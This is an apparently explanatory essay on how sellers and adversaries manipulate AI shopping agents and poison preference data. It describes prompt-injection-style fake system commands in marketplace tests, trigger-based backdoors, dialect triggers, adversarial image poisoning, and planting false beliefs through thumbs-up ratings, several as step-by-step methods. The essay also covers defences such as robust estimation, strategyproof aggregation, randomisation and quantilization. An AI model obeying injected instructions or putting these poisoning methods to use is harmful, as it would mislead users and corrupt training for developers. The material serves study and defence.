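Sellers make smaller promises than Pascal's mugger, but they make them to agents that spend real money. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much extra an AI shopper will pay because of one sentence in a listing. They showed a model two products with equivalent specifications, ratings and prices, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. They varied which product carried the sentence, and also which came first, because the models favoured the first one. The main dataset has 113,472 trials on seven language models. They also tested Jev, a model that outputs choice probabilities directly instead of writing text.

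These are the extra prices, as percentages, that four of the models accepted for headphones:

| Sentence added to the listing | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Sonnet | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 13.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 15.1 | 8.0 | 15.4 |
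| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8 | 14.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (the other listing: one in ten returns it) | 22.3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 |

The last row gives the clearest evidence of a mistake. Both listings report the same fact, yet GPT-4o would pay about $29 more for a $130 pair of headphones because of the wording. The other rows are harder to interpret, since a best-seller may be a better product. The study stipulated that every claim was true, but the shopper could not check them. In a real shop, a dishonest seller could write 100,000 as easily as 1,000. In this test, the models would pay larger premiums for larger claims and did not discount them the way Pascal discounted the promise of 20,000 livres.

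Counting how often a model picks a product would have missed most of these differences. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the low-stock product in 95% of trials, but it switched once that product cost about 2% more. It chose the "nine in ten" product less often, in 72% of trials, but kept choosing it up to an average premium of 22%. A model may also accept only a low premium because it is very sensitive to price. Claude Sonnet, for example, also favored the product experts recommended when prices were equal, but switched at even a small premium.

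### Rewriting a listing

A seller can also search for the best wording. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock online shop called ACES, where a shopping agent sees eight products on a page and buys one for a customer with no stated preferences. The researchers recorded what each model bought over 200 trials, then randomly picked one product that had sold at least once. They gave a second AI system the page and every product's market share, and asked it to rewrite that product's description to appeal to the shopper without inventing features. They then repeated the same 200 trials with the new description.

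One rewrite raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but the largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover. The seller's system made only one attempt and didn't test drafts on the shopper, so repeated attempts might produce larger gains. Price, ratings and reviews were unchanged, so the gain came entirely from wording that the seller controls. This doesn't prove that the shopper was wrong, because clearer text may reveal real merits.

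The shoppers gave some weight to who was making a claim. If a product had a 10% chance of being chosen, labelling it as sponsored lowered that chance to between 8% and 9%, while the shop's own "Overall Pick" badge raised it to between 20% and 43%. Position on the page had effects of similar size. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the best places in the top row made it about five times as likely to sell. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

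These models date from 2025. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and again report, on a poster for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, that AI-written descriptions can raise market share significantly. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort, so the person who configures a shopping agent may be able to reduce the effect of position by paying for more computation.

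### False claims and fast replies

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation from Microsoft, put AI agents on both sides of a market. Assistants looked for the restaurant or building contractor that met a customer's needs at the lowest price, and exchanged messages with the businesses' agents. Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions: invented awards, customer numbers and reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rivals, or instructions disguised as system commands, like those that authors had hidden in papers for AI reviewers.

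Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though Gemini sometimes followed a fake emergency notice to avoid all other restaurants. The fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the manipulative business. Invented awards and popularity also worked on the two small models. In this experiment, stronger models were generally much harder to deceive with crude text.

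Businesses could also exploit the same models without deceiving them. The assistants accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever accepted the third, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by making a better offer. Under some conditions, even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best at resisting false claims, accepted the first proposal every time.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total value customers received fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that assistants with more options contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept one of the early replies. If so, a seller with a poor product could profit by flooding the search results with listings and replying first, even if its listings were all true.

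Sellers may stop benefiting from such tactics once many of them adopt them. Buecheler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which specially written web pages got commercial search assistants to promote one seller's products and disparage competitors'. Each seller had a reason to attack, but as more sellers did so, the assistants recommended every product less often.

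## What happens when the adversary supplies the preference data?

An adversary who supplies part of the agent's evidence can change the estimate, instead of searching for options that the estimate already overrates. False preference data shifts the posterior mean. It usually also makes the agent more certain, because an agent using Bayes' rule counts it as extra evidence. It does the most damage on questions where the agent has received few honest answers.

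### Twenty-five false votes

Suppose an agent wants to know what share of people prefer answer A to answer B. It starts with a uniform prior, under which every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After a votes for A and b votes for B, its posterior has

mean m = (a + 1)/(a + b + 2),

standard deviation = √(m(1 − m)/(a + b + 3)).

With 60 honest votes for A and 40 for B, the agent's estimate of the share of people who prefer A has a mean of 0.598 and a standard deviation of 0.048. The agent is about 98% sure that most people prefer A. An adversary then adds 25 false votes for B. The mean falls to 0.480 and the standard deviation to 0.044, so the agent gives only a 33% chance that most people prefer A. The estimate from the honest votes alone lies 2.7 standard deviations above the new mean, so the agent would regard the right answer as very unlikely.

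The agent's arithmetic is correct, but as with the forged lamp purchase, it wrongly assumes that every record came from an honest source. It becomes more certain because it believes it has heard from 125 people instead of 100.

False votes sometimes do raise the uncertainty enough to serve as a warning. If the honest votes had split 95 to 5, adding 25 false votes for B would have raised the standard deviation from 0.023 to 0.038, because the nearly unanimous honest votes would have left little uncertainty. An adversary is harder to notice on questions where people already disagree.

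Flipping votes takes fewer changes than adding or deleting them. To push the mean for the 60 to 40 question below one half, an adversary has to add 21 votes for B or delete 21 votes for A, but has to flip only 11, because each flip takes a vote from A and gives it to B. Deletion leaves the agent less certain than before, with a standard deviation of 0.055.

### Why rarely compared cases are cheap to attack

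One more false vote for B lowers the mean by m/(a + b + 3). The effect is therefore almost inversely proportional to the number of votes the agent already has:

| Honest votes, A to B | Posterior mean | Drop from one false vote | False votes needed to put B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.583 | 0.045 | 3 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.598 | 0.006 | 21 |
| 600 to 400 | 0.600 | 0.0006 | 201 |

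With 201 false votes, an adversary could reverse the result on one heavily studied question, or on 67 questions that have ten honest votes each. The difference is somewhat smaller for a reward model, because it also learns from similar questions. But where all the similar questions are also rare, it still takes few false votes to outweigh the honest ones.

Attacking a rare question is worthwhile only if somebody will eventually ask it. The adversary can invent a question and ask it itself. It picks an odd phrase that appears in no honest comparison, so the table has no honest votes on prompts containing that phrase. It then supplies comparisons in which bad answers to such prompts win, and later submits a prompt containing the phrase. Security researchers call the phrase a trigger and the planted behaviour a backdoor.

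### Early attacks on preference data

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes label-flipping attacks, which change only the labels, from clean-label attacks, which alter the examples and leave the labels correct. Most backdoor attacks change both the examples and the labels.

Early work on poisoning chatbots used flipped labels and triggers, and *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) reviews some of it. In an attack called RankPoison, a malicious annotator reversed a small share of the comparisons to favour longer answers. The resulting chatbot wrote noticeably longer answers but otherwise seemed well behaved. In another version, it wrote longer answers only when the prompt began with a particular word. The annotator needed control over some labels but no access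 to the training process.

PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark, tested many models on two kinds of attack. One made a chatbot mention a chosen brand or politician, and the other made it less helpful or more toxic when a trigger appeared. The effect grew log-linearly with the share of poisoned data, which PoisonBench interprets to mean that a small increase in that share can have a disproportionately large effect. The chatbots also often reacted to variants of the trigger that were absent from the training data, so blocking the exact phrase would not remove the backdoor.

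A trigger can be a dialect rather than an odd phrase, in which case ordinary users activate it and the attacker never has to type it. Abbas and colleagues used African American Vernacular English, which is under-represented in training data. They paired prompts in that dialect with toxic replies and mixed them into a set of ordinary examples, which the model learned to imitate rather than compare. When the toxic examples made up 1% of the data, a small Llama model became markedly more toxic in its replies to prompts in the dialect, while its replies to standard English changed comparatively little.

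### How many comparisons does an attacker need?

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) approaches the question mathematically. The attacker wants to make the trained system behave in one particular way while adding as few invented comparisons as possible. It knows the honest data, the training method and the model that training starts from, and it can invent pairs of answers that differ in any way it likes.

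Their analysis shows what the most efficient false comparison looks like. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison stops pulling on the scores once the scores already predict its label with confidence. Let x be the gap between the two answers' scores under the scoring that the attacker wants the system to learn. The comparison's pull towards that scoring is then

x / (1 + eˣ),

which reaches its maximum of about 0.28 when x is about 1.28. At that point the desired scoring gives the false label a probability of 78%. The attacker therefore gains little from absurdly one-sided comparisons. It does best by repeating one on which the corrupted system would be fairly sure, but not certain.

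With no honest data, the number of comparisons an attacker needs grows with the square of the distance between the attacker's target and the starting model. This result concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model and penalises it for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty strength of 1, the attacker needs about 360 comparisons at a distance of 10 and about 1,440 at a distance of 20.

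When the dataset also contains honest data, the number of poisoned examples that Nika and colleagues prove sufficient for an attack rises in proportion to the amount of honest data. A large dataset may still be unsafe, because fewer poisoned examples might also be enough. Their lower limit for DPO falls as the honest dataset grows, and eventually becomes too low to rule out any attack. They also find that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to training with a reward model, as the target moves further from the starting model. These results assume that scores are a weighted sum of known features, which considerably simplifies a large language model.

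An attacker that can only flip existing labels has less freedom, because it must work with the questions already in the dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, found that in a simplified version of DPO, each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, whatever the model's current parameters. The attacker can therefore list the shift from every possible flip and look for a small set of flips whose shifts add up to the one it needs.

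The same fact limits the attack. If no single flip can push by more than 0.2 and the target requires a push of 2, the attacker needs at least ten flips, and maybe many more if the available pushes point in different directions. Yang and colleagues turn this limit into a test that a defender could run to prove, for some targets, that no set of K flips can succeed.

One study tested two methods of searching for labels to flip, using a dataset of real human preferences. The attacker had access to the full dataset and the learner's training objective. It flipped 7 of 50 labels (14%) in one test and 10 of 401 (2.5%) in another. In the smaller test, the faster method found the flips in about a seventh of a millisecond, and after retraining on the altered labels, the system's behaviour was about 19 times as far from the honest version as from the attacker's target. However, each target was constructed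 by choosing some flips first and seeing what behaviour they produced. The tests therefore show that an attacker can quickly find a small set of flips when one exists, but not how often one exists for a target that somebody would want.

Knowledge of a reward model's inner workings can also help an attacker choose which labels to flip. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) broke a reward model's internal activity down into features that people can interpret, such as one for harmful or explicit content. They used these features to rank about 102,000 comparisons by how much each contributed to safety, then flipped the labels on a small share at the top. Reward models trained on the result scored substantially worse on safety and almost the same on ordinary chat, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed the damage. Discarding the lowest-ranked comparisons improved the safety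 scores, so the same ranking can also help a defender.

### Honest labels on altered pictures

A developer cannot stop every such attack by checking that the labels are honest. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes BadReward, which passes this check and targets systems that generate pictures from text.

Reward models for pictures usually rely on an existing image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. The attacker works as follows:

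1. It picks a trigger and a target, for example prompts about fruit and pictures of strawberries.
2. It takes a good picture of fruit without strawberries and alters each pixel slightly, by at most 8/255 of the full range, until the encoder's description resembles that of a strawberry picture. To a person it looks almost unchanged.
3. It submits this picture for rating together with a poorer picture of fruit.
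4. Honest raters choose the better picture, and the reward model learns to favour what the encoder detected in it.

The poisoned pairs made up 2% of the training data, or roughly 900 comparisons. The table gives the share of test pairs in which two types of reward model preferred the picture with the target in it:

| Prompt about | Target | CLIP-based model, before and after | ImageReward, before and after |
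|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Strawberries | 56% → 100% | 52% → 98% |
| A CEO | Baldness | 49% → 95% | 35% → 95% |
| A traffic accident | Blood | 26% → 98% | 8% → 90% |
| A cat | Anime style | 45% → 91% | 38% → 88% |

Success rates for the complete attack, including the training of the picture generator, reached 96.88%. The attacker needs white-box access to the encoder, which is often easy to get because many developers use the same open-source encoders. An attacker that can set the labels itself needs no knowledge of the models. Attacks through a reward model work only if the generator already produces the target occasionally, because otherwise the corrupted reward has nothing to reinforce.

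### Steering a posterior with true records

Even the examples can be genuine. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, consider an attacker who may only delete true records or copy them. It wants to move a Bayesian's posterior to a distribution of its own choosing, and it can do so with nothing more than samples:

1. It draws hypotheses from the current posterior and from the one it wants.
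2. For each record, it compares how well the record fits the two sets of hypotheses.
3. It copies records that fit the desired posterior better and deletes records that fit it worse, up to a fixed number of changes.
4. It recomputes the posterior and repeats.

One test used a trial of small loans to 16,560 Mexican businesses. In the true data, the loans' estimated effect on profit was −4.71, with a 95% interval that included zero, which gave no good case for expanding the programme. After 20 changes, or 0.12% of the data, the estimate was +6.28 and the whole interval was above zero. The uncertainty of the original result helped the attacker. Carreau and colleagues observe that noisy datasets with outliers are generally easier to manipulate.

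In a second test, the Bayesian estimated how various features of a house affect its price. By changing about 7% of the 404 records, the attacker reduced the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8. The estimated effect of the house's age hardly changed, because the attacker had targeted a posterior that differed only in the effect of rooms. An agent that learns what people value from a database of their choices would face the same problem if somebody could delete the choices that didn't suit them.

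The attacker needs to know the data and the Bayesian's model, and the Bayesian must not suspect anything. Knowing the exact prior mattered little in the housing test, since attacks computed with two different priors changed similar records. Removing duplicates is only a partial defence, because real datasets contain genuine duplicates and an attacker can attack by only deleting records, which is much harder to notice.

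### Thumbs up and public leaderboards

The attackers described so far could edit a dataset or submit finished comparisons to it. An ordinary chatbot user can only write prompts and click thumbs up or down. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that this may be enough for an attack if the developer trains on users' ratings.

The user can rate only the chatbot's own answers, so to plant the belief that an invented animal called a wag exists, the user must first get the chatbot to say so. The user asks it to flip a coin and say that wags live in Africa if it lands heads, or that they don't exist if it lands tails. The user then upvotes the heads answer and downvotes the tails answer. The coin makes both answers come up, which matters because training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears and changes little when the chatbot already gives the desired answer every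 time.

The researchers simulated this by training an open model of 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them poisoned. They used KTO, a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. The model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the user had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. False financial news rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so routine testing would not have revealed the attack.

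Adding honest ratings did not help much. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. More honest votes did protect the estimate in the voting example, where all the votes were about the same question. Here, the 10,000 honest ratings were about other things, so the wag and the share price were still rarely compared.

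The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. On the invented animal and the financial news, it went back to its original answers in most experiments. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it repeated the falsehood only 16% of the time. Insecure program code was easier to plant. After the standard attack, 60% of the model's solutions switched off a check on a website's identity. Programmers do switch off that check in practice, so the attack probably only reinforced a habit the model already had. Hillel and colleagues report that DPO gave comparable results, but their figures for it are far lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. Commercial developers may also filter ratings in ways this experiment could not test.

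Public leaderboards such as LMArena collect votes in a similar way. Visitors see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. If a chatbot wins half its matches against equally strong opponents, raising its win rate to 51.4% would add 10 points to its rating on the commonly used Elo scale. An attacker can produce that gain by adding false votes equal to about 3% of the chatbot's existing votes, or about 90 for a newcomer with 3,000 votes and 900 for an established chatbot with 30,000.

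Hiding the names makes this harder, because the attacker must wait for its chatbot to appear and recognise it from its answers. If the site pairs 100 chatbots at random, each one takes part in only 2% of the matches, so the attacker needs about 4,500 visits to cast those 90 votes. But a developer may well recognise its own chatbot's style, and it can use some of the other visits to vote against close rivals.

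### Means and medians

Suppose nine people rate an answer 5 and a saboteur rates it 105. The mean rating is 15 and the median is 5. One saboteur can move the mean any distance by submitting a large enough number. The median stays within the range of the honest ratings as long as more than half the ratings are honest. If five of the ten ratings are 105, the median rises to 55, and with six it rises to 105.

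An adversary can still shift the median within the range of honest ratings. If honest people give ratings of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, adding two ratings of 100 raises the median from 5 to 6. The more the honest raters disagree, the further the adversary can move the median.

Using a median would not help in the original voting example, because votes for A or B have no extreme values to discard. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the median of the 125 votes is the majority's choice, which is now B. Counting people instead of votes would put A ahead, 60 to 41, if one person had cast all 25 false votes, but it would not help if the votes came from 25 false accounts.

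Even when everybody is honest, a rule that discounts extreme reports also discounts people who really do have a lot at stake. In the grant example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, information about the grant has a positive mean value, so the chatbot should include it. But most applicants don't need it, so the median value is −1, and an agent that used the median would leave it out.

### Learning from data that may be corrupt

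A learner can keep the average but assume that part of its data is false. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods that do this. Some assume that an adversary has flipped a certain share of the labels, and one assumes that the adversary has also manipulated the answers.

In the voting example, suppose the agent allows for up to a fifth of its 125 votes being false. If all 25 false votes went to A, then A's share of the honest votes is 35 out of 100. If they all went to B, it is 60 out of 100. The agent can therefore conclude only that A's honest share is between 35% and 60%. This range includes the honest result, so the adversary has not made the agent confidently wrong. But the agent no longer knows which answer is more popular, and a cautious agent would choose the option that does the least harm if it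 turns out to be wrong.

This caution also weakens the agent's conclusions when there is no adversary. Applied to the 100 honest votes, the same assumption puts A's share between 40 out of 80 and 60 out of 80, or 50% to 75%. The agent can conclude only that A is not behind, although the plain posterior gave a 98% probability that A was ahead.

These guarantees fail if the adversary controls more of the data than the agent assumed. Even when the assumed share is correct, they are weak for rare questions. An adversary who controls one per cent of 10,000 comparisons has 100 false votes, and could reverse 33 questions with honest votes of 6 to 4 by adding three false votes to each. To guarantee its answer to each such question, an agent would have to assume that nearly a quarter of the votes on it were false, and would then learn almost nothing from those votes.

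Methods designed for random mistakes give even less protection. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, an observed share of 58% implies a true share of (0.58 − 0.1)/0.8 = 60%. This correction works only if the mistakes are spread evenly over all the questions, but an adversary would concentrate them on a few.

### Removing the motive to lie

Some raters misreport their preferences because it gets them a system they like better. A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by lying, whatever the others report.

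Ordinary averaging does not have this property. In an example based on one by Kleine Buening and colleagues, Ann cares only about how detailed an answer is and Ben only about how warm it is. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on both qualities, and a detailed answer scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. The balanced answer is therefore worth 0.5 to each person, or 1 in total, while the detailed answer is worth 0.75 to Ann and nothing to Ben. If both report honestly, averaging selects the balanced answer. Now suppose Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. By her report, the balanced answer is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so its total falls to 0.5 and the system selects the detailed answer, whose total is still 0.75. Ann gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5.

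Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one existing method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the outcome almost as bad as possible, however many honest raters there are. The rater does this by exaggerating about a feature that nobody really cares about.

They also prove that full protection greatly reduces the value a method can guarantee. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, any strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person's wishes or always choose between the same two options. That person may want what everyone else dislikes, and the two options may be worthless to all. With k raters, a strategyproof method can therefore guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable total value, or 10% for ten raters.

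Their own method accepts a slightly weaker form of protection in exchange for much better results:

1. It estimates from each rater's comparisons how much weight that person gives to each feature, together with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median weight across the raters.
3. It picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

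If a third person, Cleo, has the same tastes as Ben, the median weight on warmth is 1 whatever Ann reports, so her lie no longer works.

The general guarantee also assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently. If more warmth always meant less detail, a rater could lie about one to influence the other. If the assumption holds and scores are a weighted sum of the features, the limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons the rater supplies, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

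Accuracy requires more data. For k raters with n comparisons each, the upper bound on the loss of value has one part proportional to 1/√k and another proportional to k/√n. Quadrupling the number of raters halves the first part but quadruples the second. Halving both would also require each rater to make 64 times as many comparisons. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound. The first part also depends on the median weight being close to the mean, which is untrue when a few people care strongly and most hardly care, as with the grant.

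Other researchers have proposed paying raters so that honesty is the most profitable choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. The payments would also do little to deter an outsider who would gain far more from a corrupted system than from the payment.

Strategyproof methods are similarly limited because they remove only the incentive to misstate a preference, and a saboteur may sincerely prefer the harmful outcome. The method then counts the saboteur's honest report like any other. The definition of strategyproofness also considers only one liar at a time, whereas a group that controls most of the accounts can set every median.

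### When most raters are false

No method that treats all raters alike can cope with a false majority. If 60 accounts prefer A and 40 prefer B, the data look the same whether the 40 are lying or the 60 are. The developer needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as ratings from a group it has reason to trust.

Rating companies already mix in questions with known answers and give each rater a trust score, as Duan and colleagues note. This catches careless raters and crude saboteurs, but a more careful saboteur would answer the known questions correctly and lie only about its target. The check also fails against altered pictures, because the people who rate them answer honestly. To find altered pictures, a developer would have to compare what the encoder detects in a picture with what people see in it.

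A developer can also ask trusted raters to repeat some of the comparisons. If they repeat a random 1%, they have about a 90% chance of missing all ten false answers to a rare question. The same effort would achieve more if the raters started with the questions that have the fewest votes, where a handful of false answers can reverse the result.

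## Does it help to hide or randomise the estimate?

Most of the attacks so far work only if the adversary knows, or can find out, what the agent will score highly. The agent could keep its estimate secret, or it could choose partly at random, so that even an adversary who knows the estimate cannot predict what the agent will do. Adversaries tend to learn a secret estimate over time, especially when they can watch the agent's decisions. Randomising gives guarantees that hold even if the adversary knows everything except the outcome of the draw, but these guarantees fail if the adversary controls what the agent draws from.

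### Keeping the measure secret

Garrabrant listed four types of Goodhart's law and suggested ways to limit each. For the adversarial type, he proposed keeping the proxy secret, for example by not telling employees which measures their employer uses to judge them. He thought this might work against adversaries of limited ability, but probably not against a superintelligent one.

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, makes a fuller case for secrecy. People cannot game a measure they do not know, and they may still work towards the underlying goal if they understand it, because they expect the measure to reflect it. But people can learn something about the measure from each reward, so Manheim considers secret measures most useful when an organisation uses each one once, as schools do when they write a new exam every year. Managers may also leak a measure if their own superiors judge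 them by the results, and people tend to distrust a system whose rules they cannot see.

An agent's purchases can also reveal its estimate. Suppose the washing-machine program keeps its 70% weight on running costs secret. A manufacturer offers it one machine worth 10 if running costs matter most and 0 otherwise, and another worth 5 either way. The program buys the first, so the manufacturer learns that the weight is above 50%. The manufacturer then improves the second machine until it is worth 7.5 either way, and the program switches to that one, so the weight is below 75%. Each further offer can halve the remaining range. After ten purchases, the manufacturer knows the weight to within 0.1 percentage points.

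If the agent returns scores as well as decisions, the attacker can change one input value at a time and record how much the score changes. With the linear scoring rule for photographs, 10,001 queries would reveal all 10,000 average weights. For a more complicated model, the same method estimates the gradient near one input. An attacker can use fewer queries by changing many values at once and keeping the changes that raise the score. Zhang's gibberish attack also needed only scores.

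Hiding the estimate does not help against an adversary whose advantage is knowing the true values. For example, the saboteur who picked the worst of a hundred offers did not need to see the agent's estimates.

### Wineries with partial knowledge

Arce and colleagues measured how much an attacker loses by not knowing everything about the model. They repeated the attack in which a winery misreports its measurements to raise a wine's estimated value to 3, but withheld some information from the winery. The table shows how far the estimate typically ended from the target when the winery could move its measurements a total distance of 0.5:

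| What the winery knew | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Everything | Close to 0 |
| Everything except the network's design | Close to 0 |
| Only the seven most predictive of the eleven measurements | 0.43 |
| Only a third of the training data | 0.73 |
| Only the seven least predictive measurements | 1.36 |

An honest report would leave the estimate about 1.6 below the target. Hiding the network's design barely helped the rating agency, and a winery with a third of the data still closed more than half of that gap. Only the winery restricted to the least predictive measurements closed little of it.

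An attacker can also use Bayesian averaging. Arce and colleagues describe an attacker that lists the models the agent might be using, gives each a probability, and attacks their average. If the attacker sees any of the agent's outputs, it updates those probabilities, just as the agent updates its hypotheses about value.

Secrecy worked better in a test on a simple regression model. The attacker knew neither the model's prior nor its data, and worked from a separate sample. Compared with an attacker who had full knowledge, this one did about as much damage with small changes to the inputs, but clearly less with larger ones. Attempts to inflate the model's uncertainty failed completely, probably because that uncertainty depends on where the model's own data are sparse, which a separate sample does not show. Even so, Arce and colleagues regard secrecy as only a partial solution.

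### Drawing the measure by lot

Manheim also recommends using several measures and leaving their weights partly to chance. For example, a school might be able to judge a teacher on any of ten measures. Good teaching raises every measure by 2 points, while drilling students for one test raises that measure by 10 and leaves the others unchanged. A teacher who knows which measure counts gains 10 points by drilling and 2 by teaching well. If the school picks the measure at random at the end of the year, the teacher gains only 1 point on average by drilling, but still gains 2 by teaching well.

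The teacher can know all ten measures and the odds, so the school does not have to keep a lasting secret. Averaging all ten measures would give the same expected rewards, so the lottery is useful mainly when the school cannot take them all. Neither method stops a trick that raises every measure at once. Manheim points out, for example, that testing more subjects does not help if the students cheat on tests.

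A school could also set the weights after seeing the results and discard any measure that somebody had obviously gamed. Whoever sets the weights could then show favouritism. Manheim suggests reducing that risk by specifying the random draw in advance.

### An inspection game

An inspector has time to check either the motor or the wiring of a washing machine, and the manufacturer can hide a fault in one of them. If the manufacturer can predict the check, it hides the fault in the other part and always succeeds. If the inspector instead tosses a fair coin once the machine arrives, the fault goes undetected half the time, whichever part it is in.

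If the inspector checks the motor with probability p, a wiring fault escapes with probability p and a motor fault with probability 1 − p. The manufacturer will choose whichever fault is more likely to escape, so the inspector does best to set p at one half. Knowing p gives the manufacturer no further advantage, as long as it cannot see the coin toss before it builds the machine.

Randomising with a fair coin can be worse than not randomising at all. Suppose a missed motor fault costs 10, a missed wiring fault costs 30, and the manufacturer wants to do as much damage as possible. If the inspector flips a fair coin to decide which to check, the manufacturer will tamper with the wiring, at an average cost of 15. Checking the wiring every time would leave only the motor open to attack, at a cost of 10. The inspector does best by checking the wiring three times out of four, at random, because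 either fault then costs 7.5 on average.

Randomising reduces how often an attack succeeds, but a persistent attacker will eventually get through. If the inspector decides each check by tossing a fair coin, a manufacturer that tries ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one fault through. If the inspector bans the manufacturer after the first detection, an average of one fault gets through before the ban.

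### Why maximising a posterior mean is predictable

An agent that always maximises m(x) is like the predictable inspector. Unless there is a tie, one option has the highest posterior mean, and anyone who can compute or query m(x) can work out which. By its own estimate, the agent also gains nothing from choosing at random, because the expected value of a random choice is an average of the options' expected values, which cannot exceed the best of them. An inspector who maximises expected value and gives a 51% probability to a motor fault will therefore check the motor every time. The expected-value calculation treats the fault's location as independent of the inspector's decision rule, but a manufacturer that knows the rule will put the fault in the wiring.

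Learning from experience does not solve this if the learner stays predictable. Online learning theory studies agents that make the same kind of choice repeatedly against an opponent that has seen all their earlier choices. If the agent's rule has no randomness, the opponent can run the same rule to predict the next choice and prepare for it. Over 10,000 rounds, the manufacturer can hide 10,000 faults from such an inspector. At least half of those faults will be in the same part, so an inspector who had checked that part every time would have missed at most 5,000 of them.

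The standard remedy gives each option a weight and shrinks the weight slightly whenever that option would have failed. The agent then draws an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. With N options and T rounds, the expected number of failures exceeds that of the best single option by at most

√(T ln N / 2),

provided the agent shrinks the weights at a suitable rate. With two checks and 10,000 rounds, the excess is at most about 59. Bayes' rule also updates by multiplying weights, but a Bayesian inspector would then always take the check with the best average. The protection comes from the random draw. It is only relative to the best single option, however, so if every check is poor, the agent will also do poorly.

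### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a form of soft optimisation, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent that starts with a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

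This limits expected harm in three steps:

1. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.
2. Let c(a) be the harm from action a, which is never negative. The action's contribution to expected harm is its probability times c(a), so that contribution also grows by a factor of at most 1/q.
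3. Adding up the contributions gives

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

If one in 10,000 ordinary actions is harmful and q is 1%, the quantilizer has at most a 1% chance of choosing a harmful action. This holds even if an adversary knows the estimate exactly and has raised every harmful action to the top of the ranking. A maximiser would then be certain to choose a harmful action. The designers do not need to know which actions are harmful. The quantilizer can also achieve nearly as much value as a maximiser would without an adversary. If the estimates of ordinary actions are accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 100, the top 1% are worth 99.5 on average.

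The guarantee depends on the adversary being unable to add harmful actions to the base distribution. Suppose an agent draws at random from the top 1% of a list of 10,000 offers. If an adversary has planted one offer, the agent chooses it at most 1% of the time. If the adversary can plant 100 offers that outscore all the others, they fill the top 1%, and the agent is certain to choose one of them. The inequality still holds, but it is useless because the base rate of harm is now 1%, which makes the limit 100%. Sellers who flood a shopping agent's search results attack it this way. An adversary could also add harmful actions to the records that designers use to learn what people ordinarily do.

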